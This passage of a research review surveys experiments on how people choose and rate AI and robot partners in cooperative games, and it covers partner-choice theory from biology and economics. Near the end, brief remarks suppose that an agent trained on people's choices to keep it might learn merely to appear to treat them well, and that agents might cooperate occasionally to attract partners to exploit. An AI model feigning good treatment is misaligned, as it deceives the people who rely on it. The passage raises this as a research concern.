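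To find out whether people value good treatment for itself, the researchers could offer some participants a bonus for keeping a selfish agent, large enough that they would clearly earn more than by playing alone. Participants who cared only about money would accept. If many refused, the researchers could vary the bonus to measure how much money people would give up to avoid being treated badly.

The researchers could have one group of participants rate the agent before choosing, another rate it afterwards, and a third not rate it at all. If the first group chose differently from the third, the questions must have affected the choice. Ratings given afterwards would avoid that problem, but people might adjust them to justify their choice. The researchers could therefore also ask other people to watch recordings of the rounds and rate the agents' warmth. If these observers' ratings predicted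 a player's choice better than the agent's identity did, the player's mood could not be the reason.

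## Does the pattern hold with other agents and tasks?

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the Coins studies, using learned agents and a game in which players' interests partly conflict. In most of the closest experiments, people and agents shared a goal. These experiments still test whether people care only about their score, because anyone who does should prefer the partner that helps them score highest.

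### Partners who share a score

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) had 114 people play the cooking game Overcooked with a changing series of agents. Each person played 20 one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents for every dish served. After every second round, participants marked on a five-point scale which of their last two partners they preferred, much as participants later did in Coins.

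The agents differed in their training partners. Some had trained with copies of themselves, some in a group of 32 agents that learned together, and some with a program that imitated recorded human players. The researchers' own method, fictitious co-play, trains 32 partners separately and saves a copy of each at the start, middle and end. A new agent then trains with all of these copies, so it has to cope with partners of different skill levels and habits.

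Teams with this last agent served the most dishes, and people preferred it to every alternative, though its lead over the imitation-trained agent was only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Preference did not entirely follow the score, since people preferred the imitation-trained agent to the group-trained one (p = 0.003) even though the number of dishes served with each did not differ significantly. This may be because some partners moved around the person while others got stuck until the person moved out of their way, as one participant commented.

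Even when two players share a score, they may want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from a version of Overcooked in which tomato soup takes more moves than onion soup. A person who dislikes onions may still cook tomato soup. An agent trained by fictitious co-play has practised only with partners that make onion soup, and it spoils the person's tomato soup.

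People's preferences matched scores less closely in Hanabi, a card game in which players rely on a limited supply of hints. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), Siu, Peña and colleagues had people play a series of games with a rule-based agent and another with a learned one, without telling them which was which. People preferred the rule-based agent and generally viewed the learned one negatively, although the researchers found no statistical difference in the scores. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the learned agent unpredictable and untrustworthy, and disliked it even when the team scored well.

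That study left open whether people would ever prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, showed that they can. Their larger experiment had 241 people each play four games with one agent and four with another, from a pool of eight. Among the best-rated partners were agents trained by off-belief learning. In its basic form, this method teaches an agent to act on what the cards and hints reveal, without relying on private conventions developed with its training partners. The earlier preference for rule-based agents also looked weaker. SmartBot, a rule-based agent, and Other-Play, a learned one, are the kinds of agent that the 2021 study compared, but here they received similar teamwork ratings.

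A learned agent can also do much worse than a rule-based one. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played two games of Hanabi with each of three partners and rated how cooperative each had been, from 1 to 6. Human partners averaged 4.1, a rule-based agent 3.7 and a learned agent 2.4. After the games but before the ratings, the students found out whether a partner was human. This may have helped the human partners, but it can't explain the gap between the two agents. The learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents that train with a single partner usually play badly with anyone else.

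Participants in the 2025 experiment earned a dollar for each point of their average score, but their score only weakly predicted their teamwork ratings. The correlation was 0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation, and it fell to 0.20, or about 4%, without an agent that moved at random.

Visible blunders seem to have bothered people more. Participants could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable. Of the presses that came after the agent played a card, 43% followed a card that the agent had enough information to rule out. Discarding a card known to be playable also went with lower ratings. Siu and colleagues estimate that doing so one percentage point more often lowers an agent's rating by 9 points on a 35-point scale. That is an extrapolation, because in games with other agents, only the random agent made this mistake more than about 0.5% of the time.

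In these Overcooked and Hanabi experiments, participants could see how the team was doing, from the dishes they served or the cards on the table. Their preferences had no effect on whom they played with next.

### An agent that ignored its partner

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025) came closer to the conflict in Coins, because their players had a joint goal but could still take targets from each other. A person and an agent each steer a square around a circular arena to intercept moving targets. The person clicks on a target, and their square heads for the best place to meet it. A target is worth up to 15 points and disappears once either player reaches it. The aim is a high team score, but the screen also shows each player's score.

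The five agents were rule-based. They all used the same search algorithm, which plans up to three interceptions ahead, but differed in how much they left for the person. The last two columns of the table show how often people chose each agent over the other one they had played with, so 50% means an agent was as popular as its rivals.

| Agent | What it does | Chosen, few targets | Chosen, many targets |
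|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Pursues the most valuable sequence of targets, whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Avoids targets that the person has clicked on or will hit on the way | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Like Omit, but also keeps to the half of the arena where the person isn't | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets for about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
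| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

Each of the 287 participants played two three-minute rounds with each of two agents, one with at most five targets in the arena at a time and one with up to 15. After each pair of rounds, they rated both agents on eight questions and chose the one they had preferred playing with. This choice did not affect whom they played with next, since each participant kept the same two agents at both target densities. The researchers gave the agents new colours for the second pair of rounds so that participants would judge them afresh.

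The Ignorant agent earned the highest score for itself, while people earned their lowest scores when playing with it. With few targets, it also produced the best team score, closely followed by Omit. With many targets, teams with Omit scored slightly higher, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Leaving the person's targets alone therefore reduced the team's score little or not at all, and people chose Omit about three times as often as the Ignorant agent.

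To find out what influenced the choices, Mayer and colleagues fitted a model of the form

log [P(choose X) / P(choose Y)] = b₀ + b₁(X₁ − Y₁) + b₂(X₂ − Y₂) + …

where X₁ and Y₁ are the two agents' values on some measure, such as how many targets each one stole, and b₁ is the weight of that measure. For each measure they calculated a Bayes factor, which indicates how far the data support including it in the model. A factor of 1 is no evidence either way, and the researchers treat anything above 10 as strong evidence.

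| Measure | Bayes factor, few targets | Bayes factor, many targets |
|---|---|---|
| Person's score | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Agent's score | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Gap between the two scores | 7.1 | 272 |
| Targets the agent stole from the person | 8,102 | 2.5 |

People preferred agents whose scores were closer to their own, and minded falling behind an agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also avoided agents that stole from them.

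The Bayes factors for performance are so close to 1 that the data provide almost no evidence about whether it drove people's preferences. The researchers conclude that it did not, but by their own standard, evidence against an effect would need a factor below 1/3. The four measures also overlap. When an agent steals a target, it raises its own score, lowers the person's score and usually widens the gap between them, so the model divides the effect of one event among four measures. Some of the effect attributed to unequal scores may be people's annoyance at scoring badly themselves.

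Score had no clear effect here even though participants could see their totals, so hidden totals may not explain why its effect was weak in Coins. But participants received a flat $5 however well they played, so ignoring the score didn't reduce their pay.

As in Coins, people's ratings predicted their choices better than the objective measures did. A model using the eight ratings predicted 84% of choices correctly with few targets and 81% with many, compared with 62% in both cases for the objective measures. The comparison favours the ratings because participants rated the two agents side by side just before choosing. One of the strongest predictors was whether an agent was "fun to play with", which is nearly the same as asking which agent they preferred.

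The questionnaire had no item on warmth. The closest items were whether the agent and the person "were a team" and whether the agent understood the person's intentions. Ratings on both helped predict choices when targets were scarce, and ratings on the second also did when targets were plentiful. Rated competence had no clear effect in either case. With few targets, people rated the Ignorant agent about as competent as Divide and Delay, but chose it less than half as often.

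Considerate agents are not always popular. When there were few targets, the Bottom-Feeder, which left all the valuable ones to the person, was the most popular of the five agents. When there were many targets, people scored more with the Bottom-Feeder than with any other agent, though the differences between agents were smaller. But it spent its time on low-value targets that, as the researchers point out, were best ignored. People rated it the least competent agent and chose it only 44% of the time.

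### Watching a robot swarm

The strongest evidence that competence can count in a machine's favour comes from people who only watched the machines. Miyauchi, Groß and Chen (2026), in *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm*, simulated teams of ten small robots searching a square arena for a hidden target area. When a robot finds the area, it broadcasts the area's location to nearby robots for a set time while continuing to explore, then goes there itself. The researchers created 125 different teams by varying the robots' speed, how far apart they stayed and how long they broadcast.

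Ninety people recruited online each watched 15 teams of robots and rated them for warmth, competence and how much they would like them as teammates. Longer broadcasts made a team seem warmer, and wider spacing made it seem more competent. The effects were modest. The longest broadcast, 16 seconds, raised warmth by about 0.7 points on a seven-point scale compared with no broadcast. Speed had no detectable effect on either rating. Several observers said they judged warmth by whether robots stayed to help the others find the target.

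The researchers then predicted team preference from warmth ratings, competence ratings and task performance, measured by the time a team took to finish. With all three predictors standardised, as in the Coins comparison, the coefficients were 0.74 for warmth, 0.92 for competence and 0.12 for task performance.

The 0.12 measures only what speed of completion adds among teams that seemed equally capable and equally warm. Speed presumably also raised the competence ratings, since the question asked how "capable, effective, and intelligent" a team was. So the 0.12 doesn't show that the observers hardly cared how well the robots did. The observers also never played with the robots, so they had nothing to lose if a team was slow.

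In a second study, 16 people in a laboratory each controlled one of the ten robots and earned a bonus of £0.50 for every successful round. These operators mostly agreed with the observers about which teams seemed warm or competent. But because the operators met a new team in every round, the researchers asked them about joint effort instead of preference. The three coefficients therefore come only from observers, and nobody has tested whether they hold for people who work with a swarm.

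### The same teammate for five weeks

A participant in Coins formed an impression of an agent in a minute. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied how opinions of an AI teammate develop over several weeks. They put 48 students in 17 teams, each with a chat-based teammate that ran on a large language model and decided when to speak. The teams discussed a problem for about ten minutes a week. For nine teams, the agent challenged hasty agreement and raised viewpoints the group had missed. For the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but was not allowed to propose solutions or evaluate ideas. The analysis covers four sessions, because a technical fault spoiled the third week.

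Students' first impressions of the agent did not seem to last. Students found it more helpful in weeks when it said more. Their trust in AI before the course did not predict their ratings, and the researchers found no sign that earlier impressions affected later ratings once they accounted for the agent's current behaviour. With only 17 teams, the study could easily have missed a small effect. The researchers had also revised the agent after the first session, which gave students a reason to reconsider their opinion of it.

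Even so, students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session. If people keep judging an agent by what it does, their opinion of it will stay the same as long as its behaviour does. The agents in Coins had fixed policies, so playing with them for longer might not have changed people's opinions much, except by correcting judgements based on an unlucky minute of play.

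The students' view of their own teamwork changed more. Teams with the supportive agent reported worse collaboration than the others at first, but better collaboration by the end. The agent may have gradually drawn people into the discussion. Or the students may have bonded over a teammate that some of them called an "annoying cheerleader", since the teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve the most. If students had been asked after the first week which agent to keep, they would probably have rejected the one whose teams later reported better collaboration, but they never had that choice. They also did not rate the agent's warmth, so the study can't show whether impressions of warmth change as quickly as judgements of helpfulness.

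### When competence helps

The experiments differ in several ways that could affect how much people value a competent partner.

| Experiment | Players' interests | What people could see of the results | Did the preference affect the next round? | Effect of perceived competence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coins, Studies 1 and 2 | Mixed | Last three pickups | No | Slightly negative |
| Coins, Study 3 | Mixed | Last three pickups | Yes | None detected |
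| Overcooked, Strouse and colleagues | Shared | Dishes served | No | Not tested |
| Hanabi, Siu and colleagues | Shared | Cards on the table | No | Not tested |
| Hanabi, Attig and colleagues | Shared | Cards on the table | No | Positive, on rated cooperativity |
| Interception, Mayer and colleagues | Shared, with separate scores on display | All scores | No | None clear |
| Swarm, Miyauchi and colleagues | None (observers) | Robots reaching the target | No | Strongly positive |
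| Weekly teamwork, Nixon and colleagues | Shared | No score | No | Not tested |

People repeatedly preferred partners that accommodated what they were trying to do. There is less evidence that they valued this more than the score. In Overcooked, the best-liked agent also scored best. In Hanabi, people seem to have objected to moves they couldn't understand rather than to selfishness. Apart from Coins, only the interception game had an inconsiderate agent that improved the score, and players earned no money for their score in that game. Study 3 of Coins is the only one of these experiments in which people's choice of partner had consequences for them.

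Competence did not have such a consistent effect. People most clearly favoured competent agents when a capable partner would benefit the whole team. Attig and colleagues found that perceived cooperativity in Hanabi correlated with competence at 0.67 to 0.84, depending on the partner, and with warmth at only 0.43 to 0.59. They had expected this because their cooperativity scale largely measures whether a partner seems capable and reliable. The results fit the earlier finding by Matej Hrkalovic and colleagues that people put more weight on competence when partners have the same interests.

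A skilled partner was much less useful in Coins. Under the original rules, the participant gains nothing when a prosocial agent collects its own coins, so that agent's skill hardly matters, while a selfish agent's skill hurts the participant. This could explain why competence didn't help in Study 1, but the penalty for competence was no smaller in Study 2, where the shifted rules let the participant gain from those coins and so made a skilled prosocial agent worth having.

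The payoffs therefore can't be the whole explanation. A direct test would use the same four agents and change only the pay, paying some participants for their own points and others for half of the pair's total. If competence helped an agent only in the second group, people's view of a skilled partner would depend on whether they shared in its earnings. If competence hurt an agent in both groups, a likelier explanation would be that people mistake selfishness for skill.

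## How can the power to choose partners sustain cooperation?

In Study 3 of the Coins experiments, participants chose between keeping their agent and playing alone. Their choice affected their own second round but not the agent. But people and animals often lose something when a partner leaves, which gives them a reason to treat the partner well.

### Biological markets

Until the 1990s, most theories of cooperation between unrelated animals started from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma between two players paired by chance. The main problem was how each player could stop the other from cheating. Noë and Hammerstein (1994), in *Biological Markets*, objected that many animals can compare several potential partners. They proposed a model in which individuals compete for partners by offering more than their rivals, and developed it in a second paper in 1995.

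They illustrate the difference with an imaginary snake that lays its eggs on a mound in the desert. A bird wants to lay its eggs there too because the snake guards the mound, and the bird's tail would shade the snake's eggs. Two of the snake's eggs survive without a bird, four with a short-tailed bird and six with a long-tailed one. A bird that gets the place can lay six eggs, but it loses the equivalent of one egg by growing a short tail and three by growing a long one. It has to grow the tail before it applies.

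If only one bird applies, the snake does better by accepting it, however short its tail, so the bird grows a short one. If two birds apply for one place, the snake takes the one with the longer tail, or either one if the tails are equal. The table gives a bird's average payoff in eggs.

| | Rival has a short tail | Rival has a long tail |
|---|---|---|
| Short tail | 2 | −1 |
| Long tail | 3 | 0 |

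Competition for partners does not have to benefit everyone. Each bird does better with a long tail whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if both had short ones, so the birds are in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other. When both switch from short tails to long ones, the snake gains two eggs and the birds lose four between them.

Noë and Hammerstein also describe real markets. Male scorpionflies offer females a dead insect before mating, and males face more danger from spider webs when they catch a large one. Females reject small insects when many males are offering food, but accept any insect when few are. Some caterpillars feed nectar to ants, which protect them from predators. In one experiment, a caterpillar kept alone produced more nectar when the number of ants rose from one to two, but less when there were many. On coral reefs, small cleaner fish eat parasites off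 larger "clients". According to *Experimental evidence that partner choice is a driving force*, clients that can reach several cleaners usually don't queue or come back if a cleaner ignores them, whereas clients with only one cleaner nearby usually do both. A cleaner therefore has more to lose by keeping a client waiting if that client can go elsewhere.

The outcome in these markets depends on how easily choosers can compare offers. In Noë and Hammerstein's mathematical model, if comparing takes little effort and there are clearly more individuals offering than choosing, the only stable outcome is that choosers insist on good offers and get them. If every comparison takes a lot of effort, a second outcome is also stable, in which choosers accept anything and the other side offers little.

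### Leaving, retaliating and punishing

Leaving a bad partner is one of several ways to discourage selfishness. With reciprocity, a player stays and treats the partner as the partner has treated them. With punishment, a player gives up some reward to make someone else lose more, as when agents in HarvestPatch gave up 1 point to take 50 from another agent. *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) distinguishes direct punishment, where players punish their own partner, from third-party punishment, where they punish someone for what happened in another pair.

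Partner choice also differs from reciprocity in how it rewards good behaviour. *Why humans might help strangers* points out that the chooser doesn't have to return the favour, because getting a good partner for a project that benefits both can be enough of a reward for the helper.

For the person left behind, though, losing a partner has much the same effect as retaliation, as the review *Biological trade and markets* observes. To compare the two, suppose that a player and a partner repeat a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs that Madhushani and colleagues used (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 against 0 when only one player defects). Anyone who plays alone gets 2 per round. The partner cooperates until the player first defects and then leaves for good.

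Over n rounds, someone who always cooperates earns 3n. Someone who defects in the first round earns 5 in that round and 2 in each later one, or 2n + 3 in total. Cooperating therefore earns more if n is greater than 3. The last column of the table shows what happens if neither player can leave and the partner responds to the betrayal by defecting in every later round.

| Rounds | Cooperate | Defect, and the partner leaves | Defect, and the partner retaliates |
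|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 8 |
| 10 | 30 | 23 | 14 |

Threatening to retaliate deters defection more strongly than threatening to leave, but the threat to leave is easier to believe because a betrayed player gets 2 points a round by leaving and only 1 by retaliating.

The calculation compares cooperating throughout with defecting at once. If both players know which round is the last, a player can do even better by cooperating until that round and then defecting. This problem disappears if the match ends at random. Cooperating is then better than defecting if the chance of another round is above two thirds, so that the match lasts more than three rounds on average.

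The threshold also depends on what the defector can get elsewhere. If that is v points a round instead of 2, cooperation pays when

n > (5 − v) / (3 − v).

At v = 2.5, cooperation earns more than defection only if the match lasts more than five rounds, and if v is 3 or more, defection always earns more. A defector might earn that much by moving from one stranger to the next. If a share q of strangers cooperate and the rest defect, betraying a new one each round earns 1 + 4q on average, which is more than 3 once over half of them cooperate. Noë and Hammerstein note that victims can drop a cheater, but a cheater can also move on before the victim retaliates. Freedom to leave thus protects cooperation only if potential partners can find out how a player treated previous ones, or if new partners are hard to find.

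In 1993, John Orbell and Robyn Dawes argued that the option not to play can help cooperators even if nobody knows anything about their partner. They thought people expect others to behave as they would themselves, so those who mean to cooperate agree to play, while those who mean to defect stay out. Cooperators then meet each other more often than they would if everyone had to play, and the experimental results supported this. Pletzer and colleagues later found that prosocial people expect more cooperation from others, which is consistent with their explanation.

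The effect requires cooperators and defectors to have very different expectations, because a defector loses less with a bad partner. With the payoffs above, a cooperator should agree to play only if the chance of meeting another cooperator is above two thirds. For a defector, a chance above one quarter is enough. If everyone put the chance at one half, only the defectors would play.

### Competing to be generous

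When people can choose their partners, a fairly generous person may still lose out to someone more generous. The biologist Gilbert Roberts named this competition to be more generous "competitive altruism" in 1998. Barclay and Willer (2007) tested whether people engage in it in *Partner Choice Creates Competitive Altruism in Humans*. Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun (2024) describe the experiment in *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game*. Two people could each donate up to $10, and the researchers doubled the donations. A third person then played the game with one of the two.

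In one version of Barclay and Willer's experiment, chance decided which donor would be paired with a third person, who knew nothing about the donations. In another, the pairing was still random, but the third person knew what each donor had given. In the last version, the third person knew and could choose. People gave most in this last version, so they were not simply giving more because someone was watching. The more generous donors also attracted more partners. Barclay and Willer also found that people were more sceptical of generosity when donors had more to gain by faking it.

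A later experiment, *Third-party punishers do not compete to be chosen as partners*, did not find the same escalation. People invested about as much when others could only observe them as when others could also choose them. This may be because people compete for partners only when getting one is clearly worth something. In Barclay and Willer's experiment, getting a partner also meant getting new money to play with, but in the later one, the chosen person moved on to a trust game in which the new partner could send nothing.

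Competition to be selected can also sustain cooperation when people rely on what others tell them. In *Gossip and competitive altruism support cooperation in a Public Good game*, cooperation increased when players could be selected, and cooperators passed on more honest messages about others than defectors did.

Sánchez-Amaro and colleagues looked for the same competition in chimpanzees. Two chimpanzees could each offer grapes to a third, which could accept only one offer. In a control condition, only one chimpanzee made an offer. Average offers were no higher with a competitor, at about 2.5 grapes compared with 3 without one. But a chimpanzee's last offer in a session was higher than its first 57% of the time with a competitor and 37% of the time without one. Part of this difference may be because chimpanzees with a competitor started lower, with first offers averaging 2.3 grapes compared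 with 3.5. Chimpanzees also raised their offer 51% of the time after a rejection, but only 29% of the time after an acceptance. They may have been reacting more to their own failures than to their rival, but that would still be enough for rejection to push offers up.

Competition of this kind could in principle force people to give away almost everything. In 2013, Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber used partner choice to explain why people instead care about fairness. People who demand too much lose partners to more reasonable rivals, and people who accept too little could do better with someone else. If both sides have equally good alternatives, the only stable division is one that rewards equal contributions equally. The birds on the snake's mound do badly because two of them are competing for one place, so their alternatives are worse than the snake's.

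Choosing a partner may also affect the chooser. In 2008, Robert Slonim and Ellen Garbarino reported that people were more trusting and more altruistic towards partners they had selected. Competition for partners can't explain this, because it gives people a reason to be generous when they hope to be chosen, not when they are choosing.

### Hiring and firing in the laboratory

In a series of experiments on artificial labour markets, people could keep or drop partners over many rounds. In the first, *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2004), seven "firms" and ten "workers" traded for 15 rounds. Each firm could hire one worker per round, leaving at least three unemployed. A firm offered a wage from 1 to 100 and asked for a certain effort, but a worker who accepted could do as little as they liked. The firm earned 10 times the worker's effort, minus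 the wage. The worker earned the wage minus the cost of the effort, and an unemployed worker received 5 points.

If everyone were selfish and knew it, the market should have failed. Workers would make the minimum effort in the last round, firms would expect this and pay accordingly, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier round. But when players kept the same identification numbers throughout, firms could recognise workers and rehire the good ones. Firms and workers formed many long relationships, with high effort and generous wages, and firms ended them when effort was low. In a control, the numbers changed every round, so firms could not tell whom they had hired before.

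*Competition and Relational Contracts* (Brown, Falk and Fehr, 2011) then reversed the numbers, with ten firms and seven workers. A worker who lost one job could now easily find another, so dismissal should have been a weak threat. Long relationships became rarer because workers more often turned down offers to stay, yet average effort was almost the same as before. Firms that had to compete for workers paid higher wages, and workers responded to better pay with more effort even outside lasting relationships. The researchers attribute this to reciprocity. People's sense of fairness can therefore partly make up for a weak threat of dismissal, but an agent trained only to maximize its own points doesn't start with a sense of fairness.

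In *Institutions and Contract Enforcement*, Falk, Huffman and MacLeod added a rule that once a firm had hired the same worker twice in a row, only the worker could end the relationship. Workers' performance fell sharply, and more relationships were very short, presumably because firms let workers go before the rule took effect. Without the rule, workers mostly performed well until the final round, when firms could no longer threaten to replace them and performance dropped.

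### Selfish agents that learn to cooperate

Human players bring a sense of fairness to these experiments, so the results can't show whether partner choice is enough by itself. Learning agents offer a cleaner test. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) trained agents whose only reward was their own points from a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. In each round, every agent picked a partner and played one game with it. Agents could see what each of the others had done in its most recent game, but they could not refuse to play with an agent that picked them. They earned nothing just for being picked, but since no payoff was negative, extra games could never lower an agent's score.

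When the researchers paired agents at random, the agents learned to defect and never stopped. When agents could pick their partners, their behaviour went through several stages.

| Training episodes | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2,500 | Agents learned to defect, because they could not yet select partners well |
| From about 2,500 | They learned to pick partners that had just cooperated, and exploited them |
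| From about 5,000 | Exploitation fell as agents learned to defect against defectors |
| About 10,000 | Mutual cooperation became the most common outcome, and 90% of selected partners had cooperated in their last game |
| After 15,000 | Most games ended in mutual cooperation |

By the end, most agents were playing a form of tit-for-tat, in which an agent does whatever its partner did in the partner's last game. Cooperation depended on this retaliation as well as on selection, because agents could not refuse a game. A defector could always pick a cooperator, and only retaliation made this unprofitable. But an agent that had just defected against a defector looked like a defector itself, so others were less likely to pick it. In the third stage, agents that always cooperated earned more than those that retaliated, although they depended on the retaliators to keep defectors in check.

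The result also depended on how often agents tried random actions. When they did so too rarely, they did not reach cooperation even in twice as many episodes. When they did so too often, they went through the stages faster but cooperated less in the end. Dasgupta and Musolesi point out that if others can see only an agent's last action, the agent could cooperate now and then to attract partners to exploit. Anastassacos and colleagues did not explore this possibility.

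In simulations, Dasgupta and Musolesi found that direct punishment promoted cooperation better when combined with partner selection and reputation. Populations that used both direct and third-party punishment cooperated most, but those that used only direct punishment earned significantly more in total. Both the punisher and the punished lose points, so the population that cooperates most doesn't necessarily earn the most.

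In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) removed retaliation and analysed the learning process mathematically. The agents learn by a policy-gradient method, as the Coins agents did. Each agent has one adjustable quantity, its probability of cooperating, and can't treat one partner differently from another. A player gets b points whenever the partner cooperates and c points for defecting, where b is greater than c. The researchers set a fixed rule for when agents in each population leave a partner, so the agents don't learn this themselves.

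If pairs always stay together or always split up, the average learning process leads everyone to defect. Cooperation can spread if pairs stay together only when both have cooperated. For two rounds, the total advantage of cooperating over defecting is

b × variance − 2c,

where the variance measures how much agents differ in their probability of cooperating. Suppose that half of the population always cooperates and half never does. After cooperating in the first round, an agent has a 50% chance of keeping a reliable cooperator and a 50% chance of drawing a new partner, so its next partner will cooperate with a probability of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After defecting, it always draws a new partner, who will cooperate with a probability of 0.5. Cooperating first therefore raises the chance of a cooperative partner by 0.25, which is the variance in this population.

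If all agents cooperated equally often, the variance would be zero and every partner would be equally good, so nobody would gain by attracting or keeping a particular one. The variance is at most 0.25, so in a two-round match b must be more than eight times c. (Russell and colleagues give the minimum as four times c, but their formula implies eight.) In longer matches, b can be smaller relative to c because a cooperator can benefit from a good partner for more rounds.

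Surprisingly, the opposite rule, under which pairs stay together only when both have defected, works equally well over two rounds. It splits up cooperating pairs, but it also leaves defectors stuck with each other. Under both rules, a player's next partner depends on how the player has just behaved.

The researchers checked the analysis with simulations of 1,000 agents. Under either rule, the population split into a group that nearly always cooperated and a group that nearly always defected, so partner choice sustained cooperation without making it universal. With payoffs of b = 3 and c = 0.1, the formula requires a variance of at least 0.067. The starting variance was only 0.05, but chance events during learning can increase it. With a higher learning rate, which makes each experience change an agent more, a cooperative group could form even when all agents started identical.

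### What rejection would have to change in Coins

For partner choice to put pressure on a partner, the chooser needs an alternative, some evidence of how the partner behaves and an easy way to leave. The partner also has to lose something when the chooser leaves. Study 3 met the first three conditions reasonably well. Participants could play alone, had watched the agent for a minute and could drop it without paying a fee. But the agents were no longer learning, so rejection could not change their behavior, and they received no reward to lose. Nor had they learned to avoid rejection during training, because they had trained with copies of themselves that could not leave.

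A frozen agent can't learn from people's choices, but those choices could still change the mix of agents if developers withdrew the ones people refused and made more copies of the others. Suppose a developer starts with equal numbers of prosocial and selfish agents. In each cycle, people keep 60% of the prosocial agents and 40% of the selfish ones, and the developer replaces those withdrawn with copies of the agents that remain. The prosocial share would rise from 50% to 60% after one cycle, 69% after two and 77% after three.

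Developers could also use people's choices during training, for example by reducing an agent's reward whenever someone declines to play with it again. The agent could then learn whatever makes people stay, which might be treating them well or only appearing to do so.

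## Do people choose an AI partner when a human one is available?

In the Coins experiments by McKee and colleagues, the only alternative to keeping an agent was playing alone. In everyday life, someone who turns down a machine can often choose a person instead, which changes the decision. The chooser may judge the machine less favorably because it is labeled "AI", before either candidate has done anything. The human candidate also gains from being picked and can become more generous in order to be chosen, as rivals do in Noë and Hammerstein's biological markets.

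People treat partners labelled as machines differently from human ones. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) covers 162 studies that compared human partners with artificial ones that performed equally well. People behaved less prosocially towards the artificial partners and found them less competent and less likeable, but trusted them about as much. The review includes research only up to February 2024, so it misses most work on recent language models. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 3,552 people in which fairness, trust and cooperation in two-player games fell when a language model was involved in the decisions. Both papers cover how people treat a partner they already have, which may not predict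 which partner they would choose.

### A game with two candidates

Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners*, let people choose their partners in three experiments with 975 participants. In each round, a "selector" received 10 points and could keep them or invest them in one of two "candidates". An investment tripled to 30 points, and the chosen candidate decided how many to return, so investing left the selector better off only if the candidate returned more than 10. The other candidate got nothing.

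Before choosing, the selector sent both candidates the same question, often about how much they would return, and read their replies. Each candidate then committed to the amount it would return if chosen. At the end of the round, the selector saw both amounts.

Each group had five selectors and ten candidates. In the mixed groups, five of the candidates were bots running on OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The researchers gave each bot a persona and the rules, but no advice on strategy and no information about earlier rounds. Players were anonymous and the same three never met twice, so selectors could learn what candidates were generally like but could not build a relationship with one of them. Points determined how much real money players earned, so the selectors' choices are revealed preferences.

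### When the bots were hidden

In Study 1, participants did not know that any of the candidates were bots. The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4, so a selector gained about 9 points by investing in a bot and just over 1 by investing in a person. The bots' returns also varied less and matched their promises better. Yet selectors chose people in 45% of rounds and bots in 41%, a difference that could be due to chance.

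Selectors could have done better by always choosing the candidate with the longer reply. That would have found the most profitable candidate in 76% of rounds, compared with the 63% selectors achieved in the second half of the game. The bots wrote about 120 characters and people about 48, even though the researchers had told the bots to write no more than one sentence.

Selectors went wrong in guessing how much each candidate would return. They expected 12.8 points from people and 13.7 from bots, so they hardly distinguished the two. In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper on the first two studies, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues show that the error grew over time. Selectors judged people about right in the first round, but by the last they expected 13.7 points from people who were returning only 9.7. They had attributed some of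 the bots' high returns to people and some of people's low returns to bots.

The researchers described this with a standard model of learning, in which a belief moves part of the way towards each new result:

new belief = old belief + α × (actual return − old belief),

where α is the learning rate. They let a result from one kind of candidate also shift the belief about the other kind, and found that it did. This explains why the two beliefs stayed close together, but it doesn't fully explain why both were so low. A selector who lumped all the candidates together and learned perfectly would have expected about 15 points from each. Nine rounds may have been too few to get there from a starting guess of about 12.

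Another possibility was that selectors disliked something about the bots' messages. The conference paper tested this by comparing choices between candidates from whom the selector expected equal returns. Whether a candidate was a bot made no detectable difference to these choices.

The confusion protected the human candidates from competition with the bots. Selectors chose human candidates about as often as in groups with no bots, and these candidates returned no more than those in the all-human groups did. The confusion also led selectors to make the most profitable choice less often, in 57% of rounds compared with 68% in the all-human groups.

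### When the bots had a label

In Study 2, the researchers told everyone that some candidates could be bots. In half of the groups, icons also showed which ones were bots. Without the icons, selectors again showed no preference between bots and humans, even though they knew that some candidates could be bots.

With the icons, selectors avoided the bots at first and favoured them later. Study 3 repeated the experiment with 18 rounds instead of 10 and found the same reversal. The table gives the main figures, but its last column is an estimate because the published rates include rounds in which both candidates were bots or both were people. With five bots among ten candidates, each of these cases makes up two ninths of random pairs. The estimate removes these rounds, assuming that selectors invested equally often whichever kinds of candidate they were offered.

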